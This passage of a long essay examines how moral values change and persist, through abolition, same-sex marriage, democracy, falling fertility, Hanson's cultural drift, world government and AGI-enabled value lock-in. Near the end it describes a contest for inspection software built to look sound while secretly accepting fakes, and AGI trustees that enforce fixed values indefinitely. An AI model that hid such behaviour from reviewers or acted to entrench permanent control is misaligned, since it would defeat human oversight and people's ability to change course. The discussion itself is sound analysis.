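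When a government gives up the slave trade because a stronger one insists, opposition to the trade spreads through the power of those who hold that value, which is selection in the broad sense. But opposition to slavery hadn't made Britain powerful. Britain would have had its navy and factories without it, and they helped spread its new moral conviction, much as a conqueror's army can spread his religion. If a country committed to the slave trade had controlled the Atlantic in 1830, Britain's change of heart might have mattered much less.

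War also ended slavery in Saint-Domingue, where enslaved people freed themselves by defeating their masters, and in the United States, where the slaveholding states lost a civil war. In both wars, the two sides held opposed values and the winners imposed theirs. Later in the nineteenth century, European governments justified their conquests in Africa partly as a campaign against slavery. Brown calls the disappearance of legal slavery an unqualified good, but he says people did a great deal of harm in the name of abolition.

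Conversion explains the origin of British abolitionism fairly well, while competition between states did much to spread it abroad. Momentum helps to explain why Britain kept the policy for decades after 1807, even though it cost money and helped foreign rivals.

### Could slavery have lasted?

The philosopher William MacAskill uses this history in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to argue that abolition was not inevitable. Machines could have replaced some enslaved field workers, but slaveholders had also forced people to work as domestic servants, craftsmen, clerks and bankers, or kept them for sex. Industrialisation needn't have ended these practices. MacAskill admits the question is hard to settle because abolition essentially happened once, in a wave that spread around the world, so there are no independent cases to compare.

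Historians of abolition broadly agree with his conclusion. Wyman-McCarthy says that almost all current scholarship at least implies that mass opposition to slavery was not inevitable. He notes that MacAskill emphasizes activists' choices, while Brown emphasizes the unusual moment after the American Revolutionary War. He adds that MacAskill is more interested in why the movement arose than in how it won.

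Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, is much more critical of that choice, complaining that MacAskill credits moral reformers such as the eccentric Quaker Benjamin Lay and neglects revolution, war and the compensation paid to slaveowners. Abraham Lincoln and the Haitian leader Toussaint Louverture don't appear in the book. Following Brown, MacAskill defends his focus by arguing that enslaved people's resistance needs no special explanation, whereas it is surprising that people who benefited from slavery attacked it. That is a reasonable way to study how the British campaign began, but a poor guide to how slavery ended in general, because resistance can decide the outcome even when it is unsurprising.

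Whether abolition was inevitable also depends on the starting date. Brown thinks it was very unlikely in 1750 and much more likely once a movement existed. An event that is unlikely in any one century can be likely over many. If an antislavery movement had a 5% chance of arising in each century, the chance of at least one would be 40% over 1,000 years and 92% over 5,000. Slavery's long history without such a movement suggests that the chance per century was below 5%, at least before the eighteenth century. But nobody can estimate the chance in a rich industrial world that still had slaves, so there is better evidence that abolition could have come centuries later than that it might never have come.

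### Same-sex marriage

Opinion surveys let us measure a more recent change instead of inferring it from petitions. In Gallup's polls, 27% of Americans supported legal same-sex marriage in 1996 and 70% did in 2021. Much of the rise came between 2009 and 2015, when support grew from 40% to 60%.

Cohort replacement explains only part of that. Over six years, roughly 6% of American adults die, and people who reached adulthood during that time make up about 10% of the adult population at the end. Suppose that 20% of those who died after 2009 had supported same-sex marriage, and that 80% of the new adults did. If nobody else had changed their mind, support would have risen from 40% to about 45%. The other 15 points of the 20-point rise must have come from change within cohorts. These figures are rough and ignore immigration, but even if everyone who died had been an opponent and every new adult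 a supporter, replacement would have added only about 8 points.

This agrees with Kiley and Vaisey's finding that gay rights were an exception to the usual stability of adult opinion. Generational replacement matters more over longer periods. About two-fifths of adults in 2021 were children or not yet born in 1996, so a large part of the rise in support over those 25 years came from people who had never been opponents as adults.

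Births can't explain the change. The ratio of supporters to opponents went from 2:3 to 3:2 in six years, so supporters would have needed to multiply more than twice as fast as opponents within a quarter of a generation. Selection could still have worked through imitation, if people copied politicians and celebrities because of their success. Polls of this kind don't show whether arguments, gay friends and relatives, or admired public figures changed people's minds.

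The rise has since stopped. Gallup found 71% support in 2022 and 2023 and 68% in 2025. The three-point fall may be partly sampling error, but the 2024 General Social Survey also recorded a reversal of earlier liberal trends, especially among Republicans and young adults. If young adults are among those moving back, forecasters can't count on cohort replacement to keep raising support.

In 2009, extending the trend would have produced a better forecast than assuming no change, but in 2022 it would have produced a worse one. Two dates picked with hindsight can't show which method is better, but they do show why treating a trend as evidence of momentum is risky. A fair test would take forecasts made on many questions before anyone knew the results and compare their accuracy with that of assuming no change.

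### Is democracy a fad?

In *Is democracy a fad?*, Garfinkel (2021) applies the same caution to elected government. States have existed for about 5,000 years, and for nearly all of that time dictatorship was the norm. Democracy became common only in the last two centuries, with a serious reversal during that time. Some small states had democratic features earlier, most famously in Greece, but they tended to lose them as they grew or came under the influence of larger states. So for most of history, competition between states seems to have worked against democracy.

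Two hundred years may be too short a record to show whether these changes will last. Witch-hunting in Europe grew rapidly from the early sixteenth century and had almost vanished by the early eighteenth, though the spread of Christianity and Islam has lasted much longer. *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise* points out that waves of democratisation also tend to recede, because toppling a dictator is easier than building courts and protecting minorities.

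To explain the recent rise of democracy, Garfinkel draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who assume that elites resist democracy because they would lose power and might lose their wealth. On their account, industrialization weakens this resistance. In an agrarian society, elites' wealth is mostly land, which voters could easily divide among themselves. A factory is harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Industrial employers also gain from public schooling, because they need educated workers. Refusing reform is riskier for industrial elites too, because city crowds can threaten the government, armies need mass conscription, and unrest disrupts complicated supply chains.

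The order of events in Britain fits this fairly well. In *On Democracy and Capitalism*, Koppl (2024) argues that workers benefited immediately from the Industrial Revolution and that Britain's greatest increases in political liberty came only afterwards. He also warns that people can lose political and economic liberty more easily than some leading theories imply.

This theory is mostly about bargaining power. An aristocrat may accept elections to avoid a revolution without coming to believe in democracy, and the workers who wanted the vote may have wanted it all along. Industrialisation increased the workers' influence. In the report's terms, it gave a growth advantage to people who already favoured democracy, which is closer to selection than to conversion. Later generations may have come to value elections for their own sake, and momentum would then help that value persist. But Garfinkel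 worries that automation could remove the conditions that gave workers this influence. If machines did the work and the fighting, strikes and refusals to serve would lose their force, and elites would have less reason to share power.

Garfinkel put the chance at about four in five that, under certain conditions, a substantially smaller share of people will live in proper democracies in a thousand years. One reader thought he should stay closer to even odds until someone had counted how often trends of this length reverse. Garfinkel liked the idea of a database of such trends but noted that historians may under-record short-lived ones, particularly in older periods, which would make trends look more durable than they are. His case for a reversal is a good reason not to assume that democracy will last, but four in five is much more precise than the evidence allows.

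### Did wealth change people's values?

Abolition, democracy and gay rights all gained ground in countries that were getting richer, so wealth may have caused all three. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that people who grow up in economic security worry less about survival and care more about self-expression and freedom, an outlook he called *postmaterialism*. International surveys show richer and more educated countries moving from traditional and survival-oriented values toward secular and self-expressive ones.

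Explanations based on wealth fit neither model neatly. They describe an unusual kind of conversion through experience, because the new values might last only as long as the prosperity does. If values formed in childhood then persist, as Inglehart held, societies should change mainly as younger generations replace older ones. That could account for a slow drift toward secular values, but it can't explain why so many adults changed their minds about same-sex marriage in six years.

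Brown rejected this kind of explanation for abolition when 80,000 Hours put it to him. The richest nations in eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery, and so was Rome. In the late nineteenth century, Britain and France used their wealth to conquer much of Africa. Within societies, the largest slaveholders were often the richest people. These examples rule out a general law that wealth makes people kinder, but not a weaker claim about broadly shared wealth, since Roman riches belonged mostly to a small elite. Brown thinks the most promising economic explanation would focus on the middling classes, who were rich enough to take part in politics, too poor to own slaves, and resentful of those who did.

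Hanson's version, in which wealth leads people back toward forager attitudes, starts much earlier in history. In *Will Design Escape Selection?* he says that foragers made important decisions by consensus and didn't compete openly, and that farming forced people to accept more competition, which they were never comfortable with. He applies the idea to war, leisure, art and sexual behaviour as well as slavery and democracy.

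The range of examples is appealing, but Hanson offers no data and relies on uncertain claims about what prehistoric foragers valued. The theory also doesn't explain the timing of abolition. Slaveholders could best afford to give up slavery, yet as a group they fought hardest to keep it. The theory better explains changes people make in their own lives, such as taking more leisure, because wealth directly makes those easier. Freeing other people's slaves by law requires a political movement as well as comfortable voters.

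The reform movements since the eighteenth century learned from one another. Brown traces the campaign for women's rights directly to antislavery, and thinks the American civil rights movement made gay rights more likely. Objections to whipping slaves also helped turn people against whipping sailors. A common cause such as wealth should instead produce separate movements for similar reforms, in places that had little contact. Abolition, women's rights and gay rights may therefore be closer to one case than to three, and their shared direction is weaker evidence than it seems that richer societies will keep moving the same way.

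## Has selection on values weakened, and would it return?

If reformers in different countries copied one another, the modern world has tried fewer independent sets of values than it has countries. Hanson thinks this is dangerous. He uses *cultural drift* to mean changes in a culture's norms that selection no longer steers toward what is *adaptive*. A norm is adaptive if it helps its holders leave successors who also hold it. Cultural drift is narrower than value drift because it excludes changes that selection causes, but broader than random drift because it includes a predictable slide back into habits that come naturally to people.

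### How a culture could lose its way

Hanson sets out the argument most fully in *Our Big Oops*, where he compares a culture to a car. A car stays on the road if the driver sees the bends and corrects the steering quickly enough for the car's speed. Selection makes these corrections for cultures. It needs a variety of cultures to act on, and bad norms have to put their holders at a disadvantage. Selection also has to work faster than outside circumstances change, and faster than people change their norms for unrelated reasons. Hanson thinks all four conditions have got worse.

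| Condition | About 300 years ago | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures | A few hundred national cultures, merging into one that the world's elites share |
| Selection | Frequent war, famine and disease | Wealth, health and peace, so cultures hardly ever die |
| Outside conditions | World population doubled in about 1,000 years | The world economy doubles in less than 20 years |
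| Change from within | Peasants were reluctant to change | People admire activists who change norms |

Hanson doesn't think technology has this problem because, as he explains in *fear change*, people can try out most tools locally. A farmer can test a new plough on one field and compare the harvests. But a couple can't test a norm about when to marry or how long to study, because its effects depend on whether other people follow it, and neighbours punish those who don't. Selection can act on such a norm only when whole communities that share it grow or die. In *Five Slogans Re Cultural Drift*, Hanson says every feature of a culture has a minimum scale at which it can vary. Office customs can differ between firms, while basic morals can vary only at a much larger scale, so he expects the worst decay in morals.

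The figures in the table are rough, and Hanson concedes in *Cultural Network Structure* that counting cultures is a sloppy way to measure variety, since people cluster at many scales. He now prefers *modularity*, which is roughly how many more ties people have within clusters than between them. To support his argument, he claims in the same essay that more of today's species descend from ancestors in fragmented habitats such as rivers and coral reefs. A reader warned that species counts can mislead, because there are only three species of elephant but a huge number of beetle species.

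Hanson may also overestimate how well selection worked in the past. He says in *Our Eight Great Contests* that farming empires rose and fell about every 300 years, often because their norms decayed from within, and that selection on norms often worked badly inside them. If so, selection on large-scale norms has been weak for thousands of years, and the modern world differs from Rome or Han China mainly in having no outside society that could take over.

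### Weak selection or a changed world?

A norm can stop suiting its holders because selection has weakened or because the world has changed around it. Suppose that a norm, such as the usual age of marriage, starts out ideal for its holders. In each generation, changing conditions move the ideal a distance $v$ further away, and selection closes a fraction $k$ of the existing gap. After $n$ generations the gap is

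$$x_n = v\,\frac{1-(1-k)^n}{k}.$$

If $k$ is 20%, the gap levels off at $5v$. If selection is ten times weaker, the gap levels off at $50v$, but only after thousands of years. After 300 years, or 12 generations, the gap is about $4.7v$ with the stronger selection and $10.8v$ with the weaker, so a tenfold weakening would have roughly doubled the gap so far. Hanson says the economy now doubles fifty times faster than it used to. If conditions in general also change fifty times faster, that alone would have made the gap fifty times larger.

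Nobody has measured $k$ or $v$ for a real norm, and economic growth is a crude guide to how fast the best age of marriage changes. But the comparison suggests that any mismatch between today's norms and conditions comes more from rapid change than from weak selection. Weak selection would matter more for how long the mismatch lasts.

Hanson distinguishes the same two causes in *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?*. He lists nine ways in which habits that once led to large families might now misfire. For example, contraception lets people enjoy sex and marriage with fewer children, pensions replace children as security in old age, and the pursuit of status keeps people in education longer. He asked five chatbots how much faster healthy selection would correct such misfires. Their middle answer was about 5.5 times, so a correction that once took 50 years would now take about 275. This is hardly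 evidence, because the chatbots learned from much the same text and so aren't independent experts, but the distinction between the two causes doesn't depend on the estimate.

### Falling birth rates

Hanson's main example of a maladaptive trend is the worldwide fall in fertility. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) reports an analysis that concluded humanity is probably already having too few children to replace itself, for the first time. The population will keep growing for a while because so many people are now of childbearing age. Hanson expects it to start falling in about 30 years, whereas the United Nations projects a peak around 2080.

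Low fertility is a poor example of *random* drift. Birth rates have fallen in countries with very different religions and governments, and chance wouldn't move them all the same way. *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It* (Fernández-Villaverde, 2026) attributes the fall to modernity, which makes childlessness easier and a third child more expensive. On that account, people are responding to new conditions, and their grandparents might have done the same in their place. Hanson can still argue that stronger selection would by now have favoured cultures that respond differently.

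He calls differences in fertility the main remaining selection pressure on cultures. In the 78-country study of attitudes to women's equality, differences in population growth cancelled about two fifths of the rise in support within countries.

He expects the biggest gains among the Amish, a Christian group in North America who limit their use of modern technology, and the Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews. He says that both are doubling every 20 years and that the Amish have done so for over a century, though he cites no census. A rare value spreads if $r(1+s) > 1$, where $r$ is retention and $1+s$ is holders' family size relative to everyone else's. If his figure is right, each group multiplies by $2^{25/20} \approx 2.38$ in a 25-year generation. This already counts only those who stay, so if everyone else just replaces themselves, $r(1+s)$ is 2.38, well above 1.

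That is a net growth advantage of 138% per generation, compared with the 20% that counted as strong selection earlier. The pressure on family size between these groups and their neighbours is therefore extremely strong, but it hardly shows in world totals because the groups are small.

For the group to grow this fast without converts, the average couple has to raise 4.8 children who stay. That means 5.3 children in all with 90% retention, or 6 with 80%. The table shows what would happen to a group of one million people if family size or retention fell while everyone else stayed at replacement.

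| Children raised per couple | Retention | $r(1+s)$ | Years for one million to become eight billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 90% | 2.39 | 260 |
| 5.3 | 60% | 1.59 | 480 |
| 5.3 | 40% | 1.06 | 3,900 |
| 3 | 90% | 1.35 | 750 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.90 | Never |

The first row is roughly Hanson's forecast that such groups could dominate the world in a few centuries if human-level AI doesn't arrive first. He compares them to the early Christians, who he says doubled at the same rate for three centuries and took over the Roman Empire. But the Christians must have relied heavily on converts. If half of all children died before adulthood, as was common before modern medicine, couples would have needed more than nine births each to double that fast through births alone. Converts can make up for children who leave a group, but the Amish and Haredim grow mainly through births, so they depend on keeping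 their children.

Critics doubt that the rates will last. One of Hanson's readers called the forecast a naive extrapolation that would break down within decades. Another pointed out that fertility in rich countries rose two generations ago, when education and living standards were also improving, so modern prosperity need not mean small families. These are fair objections to a forecast that extends one growth rate for 260 years. A group of a few hundred thousand can find farmland or live partly on other people's taxes in ways that a group of a billion couldn't.

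Retention may be the weakest point. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay that grew out of an interview with Hanson, mentions an estimate that about 10% of Americans descend from the *Mayflower* Puritans, another insular group with large families. But few of those descendants want to live like Puritans. Groups also find it harder to stay isolated from the wider society as they grow.

### Spreading without reversing the decline

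We can use the threshold to predict whether the share of people who value large families will rise, but not whether the whole population will grow. This distinction helps explain why Kolk and his colleagues disagree with Arenberg and his colleagues about the future of low fertility.

Suppose that couples who value large families raise three children and everyone else raises 1.5. Then $1+s$ is 2, and the value spreads from a low level if retention is above 50%. If retention is 60%, the value levels off at 20% of the population. The average couple then has $0.2 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 1.5 = 1.8$ children, fewer than the 2.1 or so needed for replacement, and the population keeps shrinking. It stops shrinking only if retention is at least 70%, because couples who value large families then raise, on average, at least $0.7 \times 3 = 2.1$ children who share that value.

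Between 50% and 70%, selection works as expected and the population still declines. Closed religious groups might exceed 70%. It's harder to be confident that people who just like big families would, because their children go to ordinary schools, take ordinary jobs and face the same costs as everyone else. New reasons to have fewer children could also keep appearing faster than selection removes them.

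Some people see nothing wrong with the outcome Hanson fears. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* discusses a talk he gave in 2024 and asks from whose point of view drift is a problem. If the Amish replace a culture that has too few children, selection has worked. Hanson replied that people who value things about their present culture should mind losing them, as Romans who liked Roman culture should have minded the rise of Christianity. That is a good reply, but it turns a warning on behalf of humanity into one on behalf of a single culture. Either way, if the large families win, values such as gender equality and open inquiry may become rare merely because the winners don't hold them.

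### Could hard selection come back?

Assadi accepts that people today can make many uncompetitive choices without serious consequences. Many countries, for instance, restrict nuclear power more than fossil fuels, though nuclear power is generally safer and relaxing the rules could give them more energy with less pollution. Some constitutions and features of world religions have also lasted without any obvious competitive advantage. But he gives two reasons to think this freedom is temporary.

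One argument concerns wealth and draws on Hanson's 2009 essay *This is the Dream Time*. An economy that doubles every 20 years grows by a factor of about $10^{15}$ in 1,000 years. If a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, income per head must eventually stop growing. Population growth might then push it back down to subsistence, where people can barely feed their families, as was true of nearly everyone before the industrial revolution. In The Generalist's *Modern Meditations* (2025), Hanson says future historians will call our era a "dream time" because selection does so little to correct its delusions.

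Poverty would strengthen selection because families would have less income to spare. If a creed leads its holders to waste a fifth of their income, a rich family has to give up some holidays, but a poor family may lose a child.

This argument has a gap, because an end to growth wouldn't by itself make anyone poor. A population that stays the same size can stay rich on a constant income. Income would fall to subsistence only if people kept having more children than they need to replace themselves, which humanity as a whole no longer seems to do. So poverty would return only if groups with large families became most of the population and kept having large families as they got poorer. Any reason to doubt the first row of the fertility table is also a reason to doubt that this will happen.

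Assadi's other reason is that technology changes too fast for selection to finish. Institutions that suit steam power may not suit electricity. If technical change slows down, the best institutions for a given level of technology will have time to spread. Suppose that 1% of the population holds a value that has a 20% advantage per generation, but only under one technology. If that technology lasts for 50 years, the value's share rises to 1.4%. If it lasts for 500 years, the share reaches 28%, and after 2,000 years almost everyone holds the value.

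Rapid technological change slows the spread of only those values whose usefulness depends on current technology. A value that helped its holders multiply under steam, electricity and whatever follows would continue to spread. And a slowdown in technological change wouldn't strengthen selection much if only one culture remained by then.

Hanson thinks innovation will soon slow, because a shrinking population will have fewer people to invent things. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* calls this the weakest part of his case. It notes that the economist Charles Jones, whose model of innovation Hanson relies on, says his results are "not a forecast". It also quotes Boyd, who thinks science and engineering now depend less on the number of people because specialised institutions have made them more efficient. Boyd would worry if there were 100,000 people left, but 10 billion seems plenty to him.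 Hanson answers that Boyd doesn't know the relevant economics. No modern economy has yet had to innovate for long with a shrinking world population, so both sides are extrapolating. Even if innovation slowed a lot, it might not stop.

Selection could also return through collapse. In *Five Slogans Re Cultural Drift*, Hanson suggests that our civilisation may fall so far that it breaks up, after which large wars and pandemics would weed out cultures again. The winners would then grow rich and peaceful, merge into a new world culture and start to drift too. In his interview with The Generalist, he imagines perhaps half a dozen such rises and falls before our descendants spread to other stars and become too distant to share a culture. He relies heavily on the example of Rome, and one collapse is too little evidence to estimate how likely the next one is.

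He would rather restore selection without mass death. *Four Culture Fixes* proposes letting for-profit firms run more of life, including governments. It also suggests betting markets on how much influence a group will have in a century or two, so that members could reward or punish their leaders as the price moves. He admits that many people passionately oppose the first idea and that very few care enough about adaptiveness to try the second.

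### Firms, states and ideas

In his proposal about firms, Hanson concedes that for-profit firms still evolve in a healthy way, because firms as a group improve over time even though a typical firm decays. A badly run firm can fail within a few years, far sooner than a badly run village. If we judge firms' values by their conduct, competition is acting quickly on how they treat customers, reward loyalty and weigh honesty against profit. So selection on the values that govern people's working lives may be stronger than it was when most people farmed.

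States rarely disappear now, but they still copy one another. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* suggests that by 1870 every government had noticed Britain's success and decided to imitate it, which is why people around the world wear suits and play football. Hanson agrees that there has been substantial selection of this kind over the last few centuries, and that it can work much faster than selection through births.

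His answer is that people copy whoever has status, and that the marks of status may have drifted. If long education brings prestige, people will imitate the highly educated even if the highly educated have few children. This objection holds only if success means leaving descendants. Measured by resources and power, the highly educated are doing well, and their values have gained influence. According to one listener, the economist Bryan Caplan assumed in *Hanson-Caplan* that Western culture is winning because it is better. The listener thought this was incompatible with Hanson's prediction that insular religious groups will replace it, but a culture can spread through imitation for two centuries and then be replaced over the next five by groups that have more children.

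Competition between ideas is weaker evidence that selection has merely moved. Ideas compete for people's attention, but an idea that people adopt because they find it convincing spreads by conversion. Activists compete too, but Hanson doubts that the qualities that win a campaign have much to do with whether the resulting norm helps a society last. He allows that past selection may have given people a hidden knack for choosing the right activists, but he can't think what it would be.

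Competition among firms can favour habits that competition among families penalises. Suppose that firms do better when they promote people who study for years and never take time off for children. Such firms could still last for centuries by recruiting other people's children, as the celibate Trinitarians did. They would run short of recruits only if the groups that had most of the children also kept those children in the group.

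## Could values be made to last despite competition?

Assadi argues that a civilisation could protect its values from competition permanently through a world government, strong coordination among independent powers, or a defensive advantage so strong that nobody has to keep up with rivals. Without any of these, he finds it hard to see how it could avoid an evolutionary future. The Trinitarians had similar options for protecting their ransom third. They could have asked the pope to impose the same rule on every order, agreed with the Mercedarians that both would keep to it, or found an income that no rival could touch.

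Competition can continue under rules that somebody chose for a purpose, with firms still competing for customers and parties for votes. A compromise that leaves everyone partly dissatisfied also counts as a chosen future, provided the dominant powers would have accepted it beforehand.

### Three ways to stop competition

A world government could ban practices that give their users an advantage but lead to outcomes nobody wants. Assadi cites in its favour a long trend toward larger units, from single cells to animals and from foraging bands to empires and a global economy. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and even one that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny part of the time Earth will remain habitable.

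A world government might form by consent. National elites already copy one another's rules on matters such as human cloning, though international bodies can rarely use force. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, can withhold technical help from a country that seems to be building a nuclear weapon, but it has no army. A new ideology could also unite the world. Someone wondering in the year 600 whether one state would control the whole Middle East and North Africa would have considered the Persians and the Byzantines, but not foreseen the rise of Islam.

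Conquest is another possibility if one country's economy suddenly pulls ahead. The Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% to 95%, but that is too high. Britain's output grew about 17-fold relative to everyone else's, and the same factor would take a country from 15% to about 75%. Reaching 95% would require a factor of more than 100. Its rivals might also accelerate at the same time, or hold it off with nuclear weapons. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but it has much more than a twentieth of South Korea's political influence.

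Independent powers can sometimes restrain themselves without a ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided their waters into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved along one spot a day, and the fishers enforced the system themselves. Governments also restrained themselves when they restricted CFCs, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

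Coordination is harder when the parties can't bind themselves to an agreement. Suppose two countries both believe that one would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could split the disputed territory 60–40 and avoid the fighting, but the stronger one might use its gains to demand more next year. Assadi mentions possible remedies, such as money held as security, reliable lie detectors, and robots that both sides build to enforce a treaty.

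A programming contest in 2015 showed how hard it would be to trust such a robot. Contestants had to write nuclear inspection software that looked sound to anyone who read the code but secretly accepted fake warheads. The winning program accepted objects with very little fissile material as real warheads. Technology may therefore help deceivers as much as negotiators.

Agreement would also be easier if people wanted the same things. Better social science might settle some political disputes, and moral reflection might lead people to similar conclusions. People may also see less point in fighting over wealth as they get richer. But this assumes that each extra dollar matters less than the one before, which is true of human psychology now but could change.

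If defence is easy enough, coordination becomes unnecessary. Before ships could reach the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, the foragers there didn't have to compete with farmers, and some Andamanese still live by foraging. Space might offer similar protection. In tens of billions of years, the universe's expansion will cut groups of galaxies off from one another, and the inhabitants of each group could then live as they liked. But they would have to keep up with their rivals until then, and nobody knows whether the most advanced weapons will favour attackers or defenders.

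### How likely is an evolutionary future?

Assadi turns this list into a lower bound. Let $E$ be an evolutionary future, $G$ a world government, $C$ strong coordination and $D$ a strong defensive advantage. If competition prevails whenever all three conditions are absent, then

$$P(E) \ge P(\text{no }G)\times P(\text{no }C \mid \text{no }G)\times P(\text{no }D \mid \text{no }G,\ \text{no }C).$$

Suppose there is a 40% chance that no world government forms, a 70% chance that independent powers then fail to coordinate, and a 50% chance that defence has no strong advantage either. The bound is $0.4 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 = 14\%$. If there is also a 20% chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first, the bound falls to about 11%.

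These numbers are only an illustration, since Assadi gives none. He wants to show how confident someone has to be to dismiss an evolutionary future. If the three chances of absence are equal, each has to be below about 22% for their product to be under 1%.

The 14% depends mostly on the premise that competition prevails without these conditions. Christiano's argument about far-sighted agents gives one reason to doubt that premise. If he is right, the original mix of values could survive even if nobody ever stopped the competition. Competition might also happen to lead to a future that many people would have chosen. Someone who thinks the premise has only an even chance of being true should halve the 14%.

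The figure could also be too low, because a world government makes it possible to choose the future but doesn't guarantee that anyone will, and the government has to last. A government with a 0.1% chance of collapse each year has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000.

### Would a world government decay?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the classic argument for global control in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined a future population in which some agents use part of their resources for things like art, love, humour and play, while others use everything for work and reproduction. If those pleasures don't bring enough competitive benefit to make up for the resources they use, the agents who give them up will gradually take over. The political scientist Allan Dafoe calls this kind of loss *value erosion*.

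A city that tried to prevent this by taxing the workaholics and subsidising the rest would lose out to cities that didn't. Bostrom concluded that, under such conditions, the only remedy is a policy, applied everywhere at once, that changes what competition rewards. This requires a *singleton*, his term for a single decision-maker at the highest level that can prevent challenges to its control. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictator, a superintelligent machine or even a shared moral code with some means of enforcing itself. The term therefore covers Assadi's world government and the most effective kinds of coordination, but not a world in which strong defences make control unnecessary.

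Hanson's main objection is that large coordinating structures decay. In *Will World Government Rot?* (2021) he collects evidence from several fields. As programmers add features to software, its parts become more dependent on one another, until each further change takes so much work that they replace the whole system. Legal systems also become more complex and harder to change, though reformers such as the Roman emperor Justinian have sometimes simplified them. Older firms grow more slowly, industries with very few firms innovate less, and empires rise and fall.

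The evidence about firms is weaker than he suggests. Research he cites found that a firm's chance of dying doesn't depend on its age, and slower growth is not the same as decay. He later added a study of premodern states by Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), which supports him better. They found that a state's risk of ending rose over roughly its first two centuries. But the risk then levelled off, which doesn't fit the idea that states get steadily weaker until they fall.

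The firms, software and empires in his examples can all decay without much harm to the wider world, because something else replaces them. A world government would have no rivals to replace it. In *Will Design Escape Selection?* Hanson adds that a government strong enough to manage competition would probably forbid settlement of other stars, since distant colonies would threaten its control. That ban would also prevent any replacement from developing elsewhere.

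Decay may not be inevitable. Hanson asks whether a simple, modular system with few dependencies might avoid it. *Beware Competent World Govt* considers *futarchy*, his proposal to choose policies by betting on how well they would achieve agreed goals. In it, he says he had overlooked the most worrying case, a world government that works well but has bad values. If futarchy kept a government competent, it would do so whether the goals were good or bad.

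### Machines as trustees

Stephen Girard couldn't control his school after his death because other people had to apply his will. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, might give a founder more reliable trustees. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make extreme forms of *lock-in* feasible, in which some values keep control for a very long time and are very hard to displace. They claim only that someone could build institutions that do this, not that anyone will want to.

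Such an institution would need an exact record of its values. Written rules can't provide one because they leave too much out. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about technologies invented since. But an institution could store an entire mind and ask it new questions. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), William MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that can summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton.

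Computer memory makes errors, but simple methods can correct them. In a reply to a reader, Finnveden starts from an error rate of $1.5 \times 10^{-11}$ per bit per day. He imagines a computer that stores several copies of each bit and resets them all to the majority value once a day. For a mind of $10^{15}$ bits, an arbitrary size, his method gives these results over a billion years:

| Copies of each bit | Chance that a given bit is corrupted | Expected number of corrupted bits |
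|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | Nearly all |
| 3 | About 1 in 4 billion | About 250,000 |
| 5 | About 1 in $10^{20}$ | About 0.00001 |

The calculation assumes that errors strike each copy independently. A meteorite could destroy all five at once, so the institution would have to keep spare copies in distant places.

Accurate storage doesn't ensure that the machines keep acting as their makers intended. They have to learn about the world, and if their values are spread across many habits of thought, as human values seem to be, learning might change those values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that the institution could restart an original copy for each important decision, give several copies different briefings and let them debate, and regularly reset the machines that do routine work. A very cautious institution could even ban the study of philosophy or halt technical progress.

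A vote among copies corrects random errors but not shared ones. If five copies each independently misjudge 1% of cases, the majority will be wrong about once in 100,000 cases. But if the same new argument misleads all five, they will be unanimously wrong. The three researchers accept that they can't rule out every source of drift, and they are less sure of this part of their argument than of the part about storage.

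The researchers assume that the institution starts with uncontested military and economic power. It would then have no foreign enemies, and loyal machines would replace the soldiers and officials who might otherwise rebel. Its leaders need not die, although this may matter less than one would expect. The researchers cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. The researchers think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, unless it met aliens.

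### Could temporary control become permanent?

MacAskill goes further, arguing that lasting control of this kind is fairly likely to begin this century. He estimates that about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future might be will disappear by 2100, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover.

AI could bring about each of Assadi's conditions. A dominant power could have an AGI enforce its constitution, and rival powers could have AGIs enforce a treaty if both sides could inspect them. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first could keep them. But this might come too late to protect present values, because a race to settle star systems would favour whatever values helped the racers win.

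Rulers wouldn't need all this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines a government that can secure its power for only ten years. It uses those years to secure the next 20, then those 20 to secure the next 40, and so on. He calls the point at which this becomes self-sustaining *lock-in escape velocity*.

Whether control becomes permanent depends on how the risk of failure changes. If the government has a 10% chance of losing power in every period, it has about a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or roughly 10,000 years, but no chance of surviving for ever. If the risk instead halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the chance of lasting for ever is about 81%. So the argument holds only if rulers keep getting better at holding on to power, and do so faster than the periods get longer.

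Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also argue more generally that a society with some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state will eventually enter one. This argument works only if such states never end. Suppose an unstable society becomes stable after 1,000 years on average, and a stable one lasts 100,000 years before something disrupts it. Society will then be stable 99% of the time but will go through about ten stable states in a million years, perhaps with different values in each.

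### Why preserving goals may be harder

Tomasik is more doubtful in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*. A future civilisation may be a society of interacting systems with no central list of goals to protect. Even a world government's aims may shift as its members change. He also points out that people can rewrite a computer's goals far more quickly than evolution can rebuild a brain, so AGI might speed up value drift unless people work hard to prevent it.

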